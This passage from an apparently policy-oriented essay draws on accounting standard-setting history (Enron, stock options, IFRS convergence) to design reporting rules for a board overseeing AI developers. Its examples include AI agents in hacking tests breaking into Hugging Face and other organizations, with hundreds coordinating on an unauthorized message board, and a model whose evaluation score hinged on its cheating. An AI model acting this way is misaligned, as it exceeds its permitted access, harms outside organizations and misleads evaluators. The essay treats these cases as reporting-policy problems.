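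Enron reported large profits of this kind until it collapsed in late 2001. CFO's *Enron's Derivative Accounting Legacy* (2005) reports that commentators blamed FASB's interpretation of the rules for letting the company book unrealized gains at the start of a deal. The case study in *Fair value in financial reporting* (Gwilliam and Jackson, 2007) finds that valuations from supposedly independent third parties were unreliable and that Enron's managers were much keener to record gains than losses.

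The guidance was only one cause. The SEC's staff had let Enron mark its gas contracts to market in 1992, and Enron also hid debts in separate entities unrelated to this ruling. But the panel extended to the whole industry a method that relied on managers' estimates, with little protection against managers inflating them. *A Note on Value Relevance of Mark-to-market Values of Energy Contracts* later found no link between these estimated gains and companies' share prices, which suggests investors didn't find them informative.

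The panel withdrew the guidance on October 25, 2002, almost 11 months after Enron's bankruptcy. The trade association for derivatives dealers complained about the procedure for the withdrawal, according to ThinkAdvisor (2003). Robert Herz, who had become FASB's chair in 2002, then announced that only his board would set accounting principles, as Cheney reported.

The panel spent six months on the energy ruling and 17 days on the September 11 ruling, so haste doesn't explain the difference between them. The September 11 ruling moved losses from one line of the income statement to another without changing total profit, while the energy ruling determined how much profit a company had. An AI board should therefore use its fast route only for questions about how to classify or present known facts, and use the full procedure for questions about how to measure a danger.

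### The full procedure for a rule on test results

Suppose an AI board starts work in January 2027 and receives a request from a group of hospitals. They want developers to report dangerous-capability tests in a way that lets them compare models. The board's staff might propose this wording: *For each test, state how many attempts the model had at each task, and give its score with one attempt. State which safeguards were switched on. State how many successes involved cheating, how you scored them, and what the result would be if you had scored them the other way.*

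The number of attempts can change a result a great deal. If a model solves a hacking task 30% of the time and its attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in four attempts is

1 − (1 − 0.3)⁴ = 76%

Safeguards matter because a test with them off measures what the model can do, while a test with them on measures what a customer could get it to do. The last part of the rule covers the problem METR had with GPT-5.6 Sol, whose time horizon depended mostly on how METR scored the model's cheating.

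| Date | Step | Work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| January 2027 | Agenda vote | The board takes up the hospitals' request |
| February to April | Research | Staff try the wording on published system cards and ask outside evaluators to rerun some tests |
| May and June | Public deliberation | Members define "attempt", "safeguard" and "cheating" |
| July 1 to August 30 | Exposure draft | 60 days of comment, with interviews of readers |
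| September to November | Hearing and redeliberation | Members answer the main objections in public |
| December | Vote | Four of seven votes, with published dissents |
| April 1, 2028 | Effective date | The rule applies to models released from this date |
| 2029 | Review | The board checks whether readers use the information |

This 15-month calendar is ambitious. FASB spent about five years on environmental credits before any company had to apply the standard. But the AI rule would cover only three facts about a test, and perhaps a dozen developers would have to follow it.

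The 60-day comment period would probably be worth the delay. A developer might point out that a model can launch ten copies of itself and let each try once, which the draft could count as one attempt even though the model had ten chances. Evaluators might add that escaping from a test environment is cheating in a coding test but the goal of some hacking tests. If the board changed its definitions substantially in response, it would have to consider another round of comment, as the IASB does. A second 60-day comment period and two more months of deliberation would push the effective date to August 2028.

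### The fast route for the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested on hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. METR later reported that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorized board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. A developer that has to list its security incidents could count this as one incident, because there was one target, or as about 700, by counting each agent that took part.

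The choice between counting organizations and counting agents could change which developer reports the higher number. Anthropic disclosed the same month that its models had breached three organizations during tests. If developers counted organizations, Anthropic would report three and OpenAI would report one for this episode, but OpenAI's number would probably be far higher if they counted agents.

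Existing definitions don't settle what counts as an incident. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, consulted 23 experts and concluded that there is no standard for reporting security incidents that involve AI agents. The OECD's definition of an AI incident requires harm, while others include near misses and so might cover the roughly 500 agents that were on the message board but did not attack. An agent's actions also form a long chain of decisions, tool use and messages to other agents, so it can be unclear where one incident ends and the next begins. The paper's proposals are mainly for attacks on agents, but Pustozerova and colleagues think the same description of an agent could help with incidents that agents cause.

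A panel can only interpret a rule that exists. Suppose, then, that an AI board had already been running in July 2026 and had a rule requiring developers to report security incidents, without defining how to count them. The panel could have followed this calendar:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| July 20 | OpenAI finds that its agents were probably responsible |
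| July 22 | The panel publishes the question |
| July 27 | It meets in public and agrees on a tentative answer |
| July 29 to August 13 | It takes comments on the draft for 15 days |
| August 17 | It votes on a final recommendation |
| August 19 | The board approves the ruling, which applies at once |
| August 26 | OpenAI and METR publish their reports on the intrusion |

Only the first two events and the last one happened. The ruling would have come 30 days after OpenAI identified its agents, and a week before the public learned how many there were. It therefore had to work without that number: *Report unauthorized access to one organization's systems, from one connected cause, as one incident. State how many agents took part, how many others could communicate with them, and how long the access lasted. Mark figures that may change.*

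Under this wording OpenAI would report one incident, with about 700 agents taking part and about 500 others in contact with them. It would still be hard to decide whether some agents took part. An agent that passed on a password without touching Hugging Face arguably did, and the panel could spend weeks trying to separate direct from indirect participants, as its predecessor did with direct and indirect losses in 2001. It would be better for the developer to explain which agents it counted and preserve the evidence so that someone else could recount them.

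The fast ruling should require developers to keep the logs until the board has adopted a permanent rule, so that evidence isn't lost in the meantime. Pustozerova and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act requires companies to keep certain logs for at least six months, and warn that this may be too short for an attack that develops slowly. If OpenAI had kept its logs for only six months after the intrusion, they would have disappeared in January 2027, while an AI board was still voting on whether to study the question.

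OpenAI's engineers could explain the incident to the panel, but they should not vote on how to count it. Engineers from Google or Anthropic would also have a conflict of interest, since they would be deciding how bad a competitor's incident looked.

### How the two calendars compare with new models

Claude Opus 5 had the best official score on ARC-AGI-3 in July 2026, and GPT-6 Astra overtook it in early September. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 later that month and Fable 5.2 in November. If the leading model changes every two months, it would change about seven times during the 15 months of the full procedure, and 30 times during the five years that the environmental credits rule took. The fast ruling would usually be finished before the next change.

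*The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* warns that a standard written today will probably not be enough in a year. It gives the example of ChatGPT, which in less than a year moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and then gained the ability to read and make images. An audit designed for the original product would have missed much of what the later version could do.

This is a strong objection to a rule that names a model, a benchmark or a particular danger. It applies less to the rule on attempts, safeguards and cheating, because the seventh new leader would still have some number of attempts at each task. The greater drawback of the full procedure is that people would have to judge all the models in between without the information. The board could reduce this problem by publishing the exposure draft as a voluntary format in July 2027, nine months before the rule took effect. Developers that used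 it would also find problems in time to report them in their comments.

### What the board can shorten

The fast route should shorten research, comment and preparation, but keep the steps that let outsiders see and challenge what the board is doing.

| Safeguard | Full procedure | Fast route |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Research | Three months | A few days |
| Comment period | 60 days | 15 days |
| Time to prepare | Three months or more | None, if developers already have the facts |
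| Published draft | Required | Required |
| Public meetings and comments | Required | Required |
| Approval by the independent board | Four of seven votes | Four of seven votes |
| Published reasons and dissents | Required | Required |
| Later check | Review after about a year | Ruling expires after 12 months |

FASB's rules allow a comment period of less than 15 days in exceptional cases, after the board consults its trustees. An AI board could adopt the same exception for emergencies, but two weeks seems a sensible minimum. In 2001 the panel planned to leave its draft on the website for two days, which was enough for auditors who followed the panel closely but for few others. A hospital that didn't know about the panel would need longer.

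The vote should stay with the independent board because the panel's members have other employers. When panel decisions became GAAP without FASB's approval, people from audit firms could write rules for their own clients. The board can approve a ruling in an afternoon, so skipping its vote would save almost no time. Publishing reasons and dissents also takes little effort. If a member had objected in 1998 that nobody could check a ten-year price estimate, publishing the dissent would have warned investors early.

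The expiry date is the one safeguard the fast route needs more than the full procedure does. A ruling made in 30 days will sometimes be wrong, and a board with a long agenda has little reason to return to a question it has answered. The energy guidance ended with a note that the panel planned no further discussion. If it had expired after a year, the panel would have had to defend it in November 1999, two years before Enron collapsed. The panel might well have renewed it, but critics would have had a second chance to object.

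## When legislators overrule the standard setter

A rule can pass every step of due process and still fail because legislators dislike it. *Political Lobbying on Accounting Standards* (Zeff, 2025) collects 35 cases since the 1940s in which companies, trade associations or governments pressed a standard setter to drop a rule. Zeff finds that FASB's fiercest critics increasingly take their complaints to Congress. They did so twice over employee stock options. FASB gave way the first time but held firm the second.

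### How free options raised profits

A stock option lets an employee buy the company's shares later at a price fixed today. Under a 1972 rule, a company measured an option's cost as the share's market price on the grant date minus the price the employee would pay. The company therefore recorded no cost for an option to buy a $50 share for $50, even though employees valued it.

Suppose two software companies have the same sales and staff. Company A pays its staff entirely in cash. Company B pays its staff $24 million less in cash but gives them a million five-year stock options. If the share price tends to move by about 50% a year and the interest rate is 4%, the Black-Scholes formula values each option at about $24.

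| $ million | Company A | Company B, old rule | Company B, options as an expense |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Cash pay | 84 | 60 | 60 |
| Options | 0 | 0 | 24 |
| Other costs | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Profit | 26 | 50 | 26 |

Under the old rule, B looks almost twice as profitable as A, though it pays its staff just as much.

### The retreat of 1994

In June 1993 FASB published an exposure draft that would have made companies count stock options as an expense. The SEC Historical Society's *"Worthless" Stock Options* describes more than 500 letters that arrived before the draft was published, and a Silicon Valley rally in March 1994 whose organizers blamed "7 Bureaucrats" for threatening employees' security.

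Senator Joseph Lieberman led the opposition in Congress. In *Amendment No. 1668*, Lieberman (1994) asked the Senate to declare that the rule would have "grave economic consequences" and that FASB should keep the old one. Besides companies, he could cite opposition from the accountants' institute, all six of the largest audit firms and the Council of Institutional Investors, which spoke for pension funds and other large shareholders. The Senate agreed in May by 88 votes to 9.

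The resolution had no legal force, but Lieberman followed it in October with a bill under which no FASB standard could take effect without the SEC's approval. Any company that lost an argument at FASB could then have reopened it at the SEC. The bill did not pass, but by then the SEC's chair, Arthur Levitt, had advised FASB not to risk its future over options. In December FASB voted not to require the expense, and its members acknowledged yielding to political pressure, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OTHER NEWS* (1994). The final standard, in October 1995, required companies only to disclose the cost in a footnote. Levitt later regretted his advice and feared that it had invited more meddling.

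One of the opponents' main arguments was that the rule would make it harder for young companies to raise money. An article in strategy+business found no direct evidence for this, and reported that the 348 companies that had criticized the proposal were among the most cash-rich in the country. This evidence isn't conclusive, because start-ups with little cash may also lack the staff to write comment letters.

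### Why FASB held in 2004

When FASB tried again in March 2004, the House of Representatives responded with the *Stock Option Accounting Reform Act* (House Committee on Financial Services, 2004), which would have limited the expense to options held by a company's five top executives. It would also have required companies to value those options as if their share price never moved. Most of an option's value comes from the chance of a large rise, so this would have cut the value of each Company B option from $24 to about $9. If the top five executives held a tenth of the options, B's expense would have been less than $1 million.

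The bill also barred the SEC from recognizing any broader FASB rule on options until the government had studied its economic effects. The House passed it 312 to 111, with majorities of both parties in favor (ProPublica's *House Vote 397*). FASB issued its rule anyway in December.

| | 1994 | 2004 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Congress | Senate resolution against the rule | House bill against the rule; no Senate vote |
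| SEC | Chair advises retreat | Supports FASB |
| FASB's income | Donations and publications | Mostly a compulsory fee and publications |
| Institutional investors | Council opposes FASB | Council backs FASB |
| Companies already expensing options | Almost none | About 750 |
| International rule | None | IASB requires the expense |

The Enron and WorldCom scandals, the usual explanation for the difference, can't fully account for it. They made investors suspicious of reported profits, but the House still voted against FASB less than three years after Enron collapsed.

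The compulsory fee is a weaker explanation. CFO reports that critics had threatened FASB's funding in the 1990s, and by 2004 companies could no longer withhold it. But FASB had also stood to lose its authority, and a secure income does not protect a board from a law that takes away its role. Accounting Today's *Dickering Around with Stock Options* quotes FASB as saying that the opposition had "directly threatened the existence of the FASB as an independent standard setter".

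The SEC's support probably did more to keep FASB from retreating, although the commissioners weren't unanimous. Paul Atkins, then a commissioner and now the SEC's chair, warned that expensing could do more harm than good. The SEC could not have saved the rule if the House bill had become law.

Accounting Today's *FASB stock comp rule ends decade-old debate* reports that about 750 companies had voluntarily switched to expensing stock options. Their switch weakened the claim that nobody could value options. Many had switched to make their accounts more credible after the scandals, and a rule requiring their competitors to do the same would place little extra burden on them.

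The Senate's refusal to act was the immediate reason the rule survived. Treasury & Risk's *Can Congress Derail Options Expensing* (2004) singles out Richard Shelby, who chaired the Senate Banking Committee and opposed the House bill. Ten years earlier he had co-sponsored Lieberman's resolution. Large investors had changed sides too. In May 2004, forty investors, pension funds, unions and advisory groups, including the Council of Institutional Investors, asked Congress not to interfere (NCEO's *Unions, FASB Oversight Panel, Pension Funds Urge Congress Not to Intervene*). By then it was much harder than in 1994 for a senator to claim that voting against FASB helped investors.

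Two episodes can't show which of these changes mattered most, and the scandals probably contributed to several of them. The footnotes from 1995 may also have helped, because they let anyone calculate what options cost. In its report, the House committee estimated that expensing would have cut the 2003 earnings of the S&P 500 companies by 8%, and those of the 100 largest Nasdaq companies by 44%. The committee offered these numbers as a reason to stop the new rule, but they also show how much of the cost of options the old rule had left out of earnings.

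### Fair value in the financial crisis

In the autumn of 2008, banks had to record huge losses as the market prices of their mortgage investments fell. The European Commission threatened to write its own exception to the IASB's rules. On October 13 the IASB, with its trustees' consent, skipped public comment and let banks move some investments out of the fair-value category retroactively, as of July 1. If a bond had been worth $95 million in July and $70 million at the end of September, a bank that moved it could keep the $25 million fall out of its third-quarter profit.

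FASB's trustees wrote to congressional leaders opposing a law to suspend its fair-value standard, according to IAS Plus' *US FAF express concern about legislating accounting standards* (2008). At a hearing in March 2009, members of a House subcommittee told FASB's chair, Robert Herz, that if FASB did not act within weeks, Congress would. FASB published proposals five days later, took comments for about two weeks and adopted the changes on April 2. The changes gave banks more room to use their own estimates when markets were inactive, and kept some losses out of profit. Three months after the hearing, Herz denounced the "politicization" of accounting standards, Insurance Journal (2009) reported.

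The banks reasonably argued that panic prices can fall well below what a bond will eventually pay. But neither board had time to find out how much of the fall in prices was due to panic. Both used something like the fast route to decide a measurement question, an approach that had gone wrong with energy contracts.

Congress has also set aside FASB's standards by law. The coronavirus relief act of 2020 excused companies from some disclosures on troubled debts and let certain banks delay a new standard on credit losses, according to NSAC's *Congress Should Leave Accounting Standards to FASB* (2020).

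### The income tax dispute

In December 2023 FASB required companies to report more about their taxes, including payments to any country or state that receives at least 5% of the total. Lugo reports in *Accountants’ New Warning* that manufacturers said the requirement would reveal sensitive information to competitors without helping investors.

House Republicans tried to reverse the rule through the SEC's yearly review of FASB's budget. A provision in a 2024 spending bill would have barred the SEC from approving the budget until FASB withdrew the rule. Bloomberg Government's *Corporate Income Tax Disclosure Deadline Nears Amid GOP Pushback* reports that the provision cleared a House committee but never became law. The House Appropriations Committee proposed it again in July 2025. The spending law President Trump signed that November left it out, according to CFO Dive, and FASB chair Richard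 Jones said companies would apply the rule in their 2025 accounts.

An AI law could make this tactic harder to use by letting the board collect the previous year's fee until the regulator approves a new one. Congress could still cut off the money, but it would have to say so in the law.

### How New York's AI law changed

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, a safety and reporting law for frontier developers, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul had until December to sign it, veto it, or demand changes in return for her signature. Lapowsky reported in *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* that she proposed replacing the whole text with California's weaker law. Legislators won back a few provisions, and Hochul signed the bill in December on condition that they amend it.

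The amended version, which she signed on March 27, 2026, dropped the requirement for a yearly independent audit and the ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). It also changed what developers must report. The San Francisco Public Press gives the example of a thief who steals a model's weights. The original law would have required the developer to report the theft itself, but the amended one requires a report only if the theft leads to death or injury.

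The industry had campaigned hard for changes. Leading the Future, a political committee with more than $100 million to spend, attacked Alex Bores, one of the law's two sponsors, who was running for Congress. The committee's backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Another group spent more than $100,000 on online advertisements. The other sponsor, Andrew Gounardes, told the San Francisco Public Press that he had "felt a lot of pressure from the VC [venture capital] community".

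None of this proves that lobbying changed Hochul's mind. Her spokesperson told Lapowsky that donations have no effect on her decisions, and Bores had held a fundraiser that brought in about $250,000 for her campaign. Lapowsky's sources said that her proposal went further than New York's own technology lobby had asked. Matching California gives developers one set of rules to follow, which is a legitimate aim. But opinion in New York had favored the stronger version, with 73 of 79 letters to legislators supporting the bill.

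The amendments also let a new state office write further reporting rules, which California's law doesn't allow. The details of what developers report may therefore depend on officials whom lobbyists can approach about each rule.

### What an AI board should expect

Leading the Future has $100 million behind it, enough to fund a $40 million-a-year AI board for two and a half years. The committee says laws like the RAISE Act would "open the door for China". An AI board would hear this argument against almost any rule, much as FASB heard that expensing options would ruin Silicon Valley. Technology companies kept growing after 2005, though many replaced options with ordinary shares.

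When only a few companies prepare reports, it is also easier for some of them to disagree publicly with the rest. Anthropic publicly supported California's law, after lobbying to influence it, while OpenAI's president was funding the campaign against New York's. In 2004, only a small minority of public companies already expensed stock options. If two of five developers already used an AI board's voluntary format, 40% of the industry could testify that it was workable.

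Readers of AI safety reports, such as hospitals and public health agencies, will be harder to organize than investors. They have no counterpart to the Council of Institutional Investors, and they can't form one in three weeks, which is all the time FASB had in 2009. The trustees could set up a standing council of readers before legislators first try to overrule the board, and have it comment on every draft. The council should be free to oppose the board, as investors did in 1994, or legislators will dismiss it as the board's lobby.

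An AI board that has to weaken a disclosure rule should let developers report a number less prominently before it lets them omit it. For example, if developers defeat a rule that puts the score from a single attempt at the top of a system card, the board could still require that score in an appendix, as FASB required the cost of stock options in a footnote. Researchers could then collect these figures and show how much the headline scores depend on repeated attempts.

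### The case for letting legislators decide

Lieberman had a serious argument. McCormick (1993) reports in *S.1175 to overturn FASB's stock option ruling* that he conceded FASB's approach might be defensible as accounting theory but said it would hurt job creation. Weighing better accounts against jobs is a political choice, and voters can remove a senator but not a member of FASB. FASB's authority also came from Congress, through the SEC. Lieberman (1993) added that FASB was breaking its promise to issue rules only when their expected benefits exceeded their costs.

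The argument is stronger for AI because a rule on what developers disclose about biological weapons could affect national security, and the board was not elected to make that judgment. Experts also make mistakes, as the energy-trading guidance showed.

FASB's trustees replied in 2004 that the integrity of accounting standards would be "dangerously compromised" once Congress set them through politics, CFO reported. The House bill supports their warning. A legislature can reasonably decide to encourage stock options, but it has no good reason to order companies to assume that share prices never move. Congress could have helped start-ups more honestly with a tax break, which doesn't make their profits look larger than they are. Lieberman's 1993 bill would also have changed how options were taxed.

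The same distinction applies to New York. Lowering fines and ending the release ban are policy choices that elected officials are entitled to make. Allowing a developer not to report stolen model weights is harder to defend on democratic grounds, because voters need that information to judge those choices.

Elected officials should therefore be able to reject an AI board's rule but not rewrite it. The law that recognizes the board could delay each new rule for 60 days, during which Congress could block it by passing an ordinary law that names the rule. A later Congress could still write its own formula, but blocking the rule would be simpler. Under this procedure, the 88 senators in 1994 would have needed the House and President Clinton to join them to block a rule.

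## Aligning reporting rules across countries

New York copied much of California's AI law, so developers don't have to write very different reports for the two states. They still face other rules in the European Union and Illinois, and Australia is planning its own. Accounting had the same problem on a larger scale. From 2002, FASB and the IASB tried to remove the differences between their standards, but succeeded only on some topics.

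### From Norwalk to the 2012 staff report

The boards met in Norwalk, Connecticut, on September 18, 2002, and pledged in *The Norwalk Agreement* (2002) to make their standards "fully compatible" as soon as practicable and to keep them that way. According to the Journal of Accountancy, people generally took this to mean that a company following GAAP would also comply with IFRS, even if the two texts differed.

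The boards removed some small differences by copying each other. The IASB adopted the American approach to reporting the results of separate business lines, and FASB adopted the IFRS approach to research projects that a company acquires in a takeover. Larger differences were harder to remove, because often neither board liked its own standard. In February 2006 the boards agreed to write new standards together instead of reconciling the existing ones, and they listed 11 topics to work on.

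The boards' progress report, *Completing the February 2006 Memorandum of Understanding* (2008), counted seven topics on which they had finished a common standard, reached similar conclusions or were working jointly. That count was generous, since only one of the seven, business combinations, had a finished common standard, and the boards had decided not to start a project on another, intangible assets.

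In response to this progress, the SEC relaxed a requirement for foreign companies before IFRS and GAAP were fully aligned. Foreign companies listed in the United States had to reconcile their accounts to GAAP by listing every adjustment that separated their profit figure from the GAAP one. If a company earned $500 million under IFRS and $430 million under GAAP, the reconciliation explained the $70 million difference. In 2007 the SEC voted unanimously to drop this requirement for companies that use IFRS exactly as the IASB issues them. The final rule, *Acceptance From Foreign Private Issuers of Financial Statements* (2008), requires a company to state its compliance "explicitly and unreservedly" and its auditor to agree. A company that uses its own country's variant of IFRS still has to reconcile.

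The SEC received about 125 letters on the proposal. Some investors and analysts argued that the two sets of standards were still too far apart, citing large gaps in net income in existing reconciliations. They also feared that ending reconciliation would slow or stop convergence. The SEC instead expected acceptance to encourage more companies to use IFRS and help it become a global standard.

The SEC next considered whether American companies should use IFRS too. Under a 2008 plan, it would decide in 2011, and companies might switch from 2014, according to the IFRS Foundation (2012). The SEC did not decide in 2011, and its staff published a final report on July 13, 2012. *Remarks Before the 2012 AICPA Conference on Current SEC and PCAOB Developments*, a speech by an SEC accountant that December, summarized the findings (Minke-Girard, 2012). The vast majority of market participants opposed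 making the IASB's standards directly authoritative. American laws and private contracts refer to GAAP throughout, and IFRS was still underdeveloped on insurance, mining and oil, and regulated utilities.

An indirect route had more support. WilmerHale's *SEC Staff Issues IFRS Report* describes one version, "condorsement", in which FASB would keep GAAP but incorporate international standards into it over time. The staff did not recommend a route, and the SEC's *Work Plan for the Consideration of Incorporating International Financial Reporting Standards* (2012) opens with a note that the commissioners needed further analysis before deciding. The commissioners never decided, and American companies still use GAAP.

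The United States had influence over the international standards without adopting them. The IFRS Foundation noted that Americans held 20% to 25% of the seats in its bodies, while American money made up less than 10% of what countries contributed. A government that can shape other countries' rules while keeping its own has less reason to switch.

### What converged and what did not

| Topic | Result | Remaining difference |
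| --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | Converged in 2014 | Very little |
| Leases | Partly converged in 2016 | When a company records the cost |
| Loan losses | Diverged | How much a bank sets aside for healthy loans |

IAS Plus calls the two revenue standards "fully converged". A company that collects $36 million for a three-year subscription would normally record $12 million a year under either one.

The boards agreed that companies should show most leases as debts but disagreed about how to spread the cost over the lease. Suppose a company rents an office for five years at $100,000 a year, paid at the end of each year, and its interest rate is 5%. Under both standards it records a liability of about $433,000. Under GAAP, the yearly cost of an ordinary office lease is $100,000. Under IFRS, it is about $108,000 in the first year and falls to about $91,000 in the fifth, because interest is highest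 while most of the debt is outstanding. The total is $500,000 either way, and an analyst who knows the terms can convert one pattern into the other.

### Why a bank sets aside 10 or 40 for the same loans

Before the 2008 financial crisis, both boards told banks to record a loan loss only once they had evidence that it had occurred. Critics said this delayed the recognition of losses that banks could see coming. Both boards then required banks to record expected losses, but over different time horizons.

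Suppose a bank lends $1,000 million. It expects losses of 1% from borrowers who default in the next year and 4% over the life of the loans. Ignoring interest, it would set aside these amounts:

| $ million | IFRS | US GAAP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| When the bank makes the loans | 10 | 40 |
| After the whole portfolio deteriorates significantly and expected lifetime losses double | 80 | 80 |
| Extra loss recorded at that point | 70 | 40 |

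Hashim, Li and O'Hanlon (2016) explain in *Expected-Loss-Based Accounting for Impairment of Financial Instruments* that the $10 million covers all the eventual losses on loans likely to default within 12 months, not the cash the bank expects to lose in that period. An American bank therefore looks weaker when it makes the loans, and a European bank records the larger loss when conditions worsen.

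The IASB started from the idea that a bank already charges for expected losses through the interest rate. O'Hanlon, Hashim and Li (2018), in *Accounting for credit losses*, illustrate this with two-year loans of 1,000 at 10% interest. The borrowers owe 100 after one year and 1,100 after two, but the bank expects to collect only 1,058.40 in the second year. Its expected return is 8%, and at that rate the loans are worth what it lent:

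100 ÷ 1.08 + 1,058.40 ÷ 1.08² = 1,000

If the bank instead discounts the same expected payments at the contractual 10%, it gets a lower value:

100 ÷ 1.10 + 1,058.40 ÷ 1.10² = 965.62

The bank would then report a loss of 34.38 on the day it made a loan at a fair price. Critics call this double counting, because the expected loss reduces the payments and also explains why the contractual rate is above 8%. In 2009 the IASB proposed spreading the expected loss over the life of the loan, so the bank would report no loss on the first day.

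FASB cared more about whether a bank had set aside enough to cover its losses. Under the old rules, reserves tended to be lowest at the start of a downturn, just when banks needed them. In 2010, FASB proposed requiring banks to set aside reserves immediately for every loss they expected.

The boards tried to combine the two aims. In January 2011 they proposed dividing loans into a "good book", for which banks would cover only part of the expected losses, and a "bad book", for which they would cover all of them. Later that year they developed this into a model with three "buckets". FASB's constituents "bombarded" it with questions about the model when it consulted them, according to the Journal of Accountancy. FASB abandoned the model in August 2012, arguing that using two measures in one total would confuse readers and that managers could make their profits look better by choosing when to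 move a loan from one bucket to another.

The boards also started from different banking practices. American banks already held larger reserves than European ones, partly because they more often assumed that some losses had occurred but not yet come to light. A compromise that raised reserves in Europe could have lowered them in the United States, soon after a crisis in which reserves had been too small.

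O'Hanlon and colleagues coded comment letters on the January 2011 proposal, 111 from outside the United States and 72 from inside it. Of the non-American letters, 76% at least partly supported spreading expected losses over time, compared with 26% of the American ones. The boards' earlier proposals may have shaped these responses.

Pressure from letter writers can't fully explain FASB's choice. Of the 305 American letters on its 2012 proposal, 85% opposed the lifetime rule, including 99% of those from community banks and credit unions. Investors, who write fewer letters, strongly preferred the rule, according to Hashim and colleagues. FASB adopted it in 2016, after explaining that banks could use past loss rates for years too distant to forecast. Two board members dissented over the first-day loss.

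The IASB ended up with a rule it considered flawed. It had accepted the 12-month allowance partly in the hope of an agreement with FASB, even though the allowance creates a loss on the first day. After FASB left, the IASB kept the allowance because starting again would have caused further delay.

Yet both boards' proposals used the same information about loans, as the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators, noted. The boards could have asked every bank to put one figure in its accounts and the other in a footnote. That would have meant extra work for IFRS banks, which don't otherwise need a lifetime estimate for healthy loans, but readers could have compared the same figure across banks. An AI board that can't agree with a foreign counterpart on whether to report scores from one attempt or ten could require both.

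### The same standard under different enforcement

Even identical rules can lead to different accounts if one country checks compliance and another doesn't. The SEC's staff reviewed IFRS accounts from many countries before its 2012 report. Minke-Girard said that the accounts generally appeared to comply with the standards, but that companies could apply them more consistently.

Academic studies put more emphasis on enforcement. In 2012 Mary Barth and three coauthors compared companies that had switched to IFRS with similar American companies. They tested whether accounting figures had a similar relationship to share prices in both groups. The figures became more comparable after the switch, and were more so for companies in countries with strong enforcement. A common standard therefore seems to help, but more in some countries than in others.

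In 2013 Hans Christensen, Luzi Hail and Christian Leuz studied how easily investors could trade shares after countries made IFRS compulsory. Trading is easier when investors trust the information they have. The improvement was concentrated in five European countries that had strengthened enforcement at about the same time. Companies that faced the new enforcement without switching to IFRS saw similar gains. Easier trading isn't the same as comparability, and something else may have changed in those five countries. But the result is a reason not to credit a new standard with benefits that come from enforcement.

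For AI, the warning applies most to numbers that depend on a developer's judgment. Two countries could both require developers to say how many of a model's successes involved cheating. If only one sends someone to read the logs, developers there may report more cheating because they look harder for it. A reader would then wrongly conclude that their models cheat more. Each report should therefore say who checked it and what evidence they saw.

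### AI reporting duties side by side

Existing AI laws already overlap, but they differ on details that affect what readers learn:

| Rules | Who is covered | What the developer must publish or file | Incident deadline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ training operations | Under the code, a safety framework and a report on each model, filed with the EU's AI Office around release; public summaries where needed to manage the risks | Under the code, 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
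| California, SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ training operations; some duties only if yearly revenue exceeds $500 million | A safety framework, reviewed yearly, and a transparency report with each new model | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large developers, defined much as in California | Much the same documents as in California; a new state office can ask for more | 72 hours |
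| Australia's plan | "Frontier AI" companies, not yet defined | A safety and security framework | "Rapidly", with no number yet |

Illinois's SB 315 differs from the other American laws mainly by requiring an annual independent audit, a requirement that New York dropped. An Illinois auditor could examine the evidence behind a report that a developer also publishes in California, so readers elsewhere would benefit if the auditor's findings were public.

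The European code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign it still has to comply with the Act and show the AI Office how it does so. The Act and the code let the AI Office see more than the public does, whereas California's law relies more on what developers publish on their websites. California's duties to publish frameworks and report serious incidents date from January 2026, according to Gadinis.

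Rules with similar headings can have different requirements. In the extracts METR quotes, California asks large developers to describe how they define and assess dangerous thresholds, and says these "may include multiple-tiered thresholds". The European code requires measurable tiers, including at least one above the model's current level. A developer whose only threshold was "a serious increase in risk" might satisfy California's wording but not Europe's.

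The definition of "incident" varies more. Suppose a thief copies a model's weights, the developer finds out on March 1, and nobody is hurt. The European code requires the developer to report the theft within five days, by March 6. California, and New York since its amendments, require a report only if the theft leads to death or injury, so the developer would not have to report it in either state.

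Australia may choose the broader approach. Its plan followed an OpenAI agent's intrusion into a government health website that included a portal for Medicare statistics. The government called the company's disclosure inadequate. According to Piper Alderman, the government accepted 18 recommendations from an official review. They include considering deadlines for reporting misaligned behavior and cyberattacks by AI agents, and exploring protections for companies that report near misses. An intrusion with no injuries could easily fall outside California's definition.

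Some of these differences are accidents of drafting, and others reflect political choices or national legal systems:

| Subject | What could share one definition | What will probably stay national |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coverage | How to count training operations, including later fine-tuning | The cutoff, and any revenue test |
| Incidents | What counts as stolen weights, an intrusion or a near miss, and when the clock starts | The deadline, the penalty and who receives the report |
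| Test results | Attempts, harness, safeguards and cheating | Whether an outsider must check them |
| Dangerous thresholds | Whom the model helps, compared with what, and by how much | How much risk is acceptable |
| Secrecy | How to mark a redaction and give its reason | What the government may see, and whether it can use a report against the company |

The event that starts the clock matters most when deadlines are short. If a monitoring system raises an alert at noon on Monday and engineers confirm the intrusion at noon on Friday, a 72-hour deadline falls on Thursday if it runs from the alert and on the following Monday if it runs from the confirmation. In the first case, the deadline passes before engineers have confirmed the intrusion. Countries could agree to require a brief first notice after the alert and a fuller report after confirmation. Each government could then set its own number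 of days for both.

Laws that count training operations also involve policy choices, such as where to set the threshold and whether to include fine-tuning. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations is above Europe's threshold and below California's. Agreeing on how to count wouldn't change that, but it would stop a developer from reporting different totals to Europe and California because only one law counted fine-tuning.

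### Three strategies

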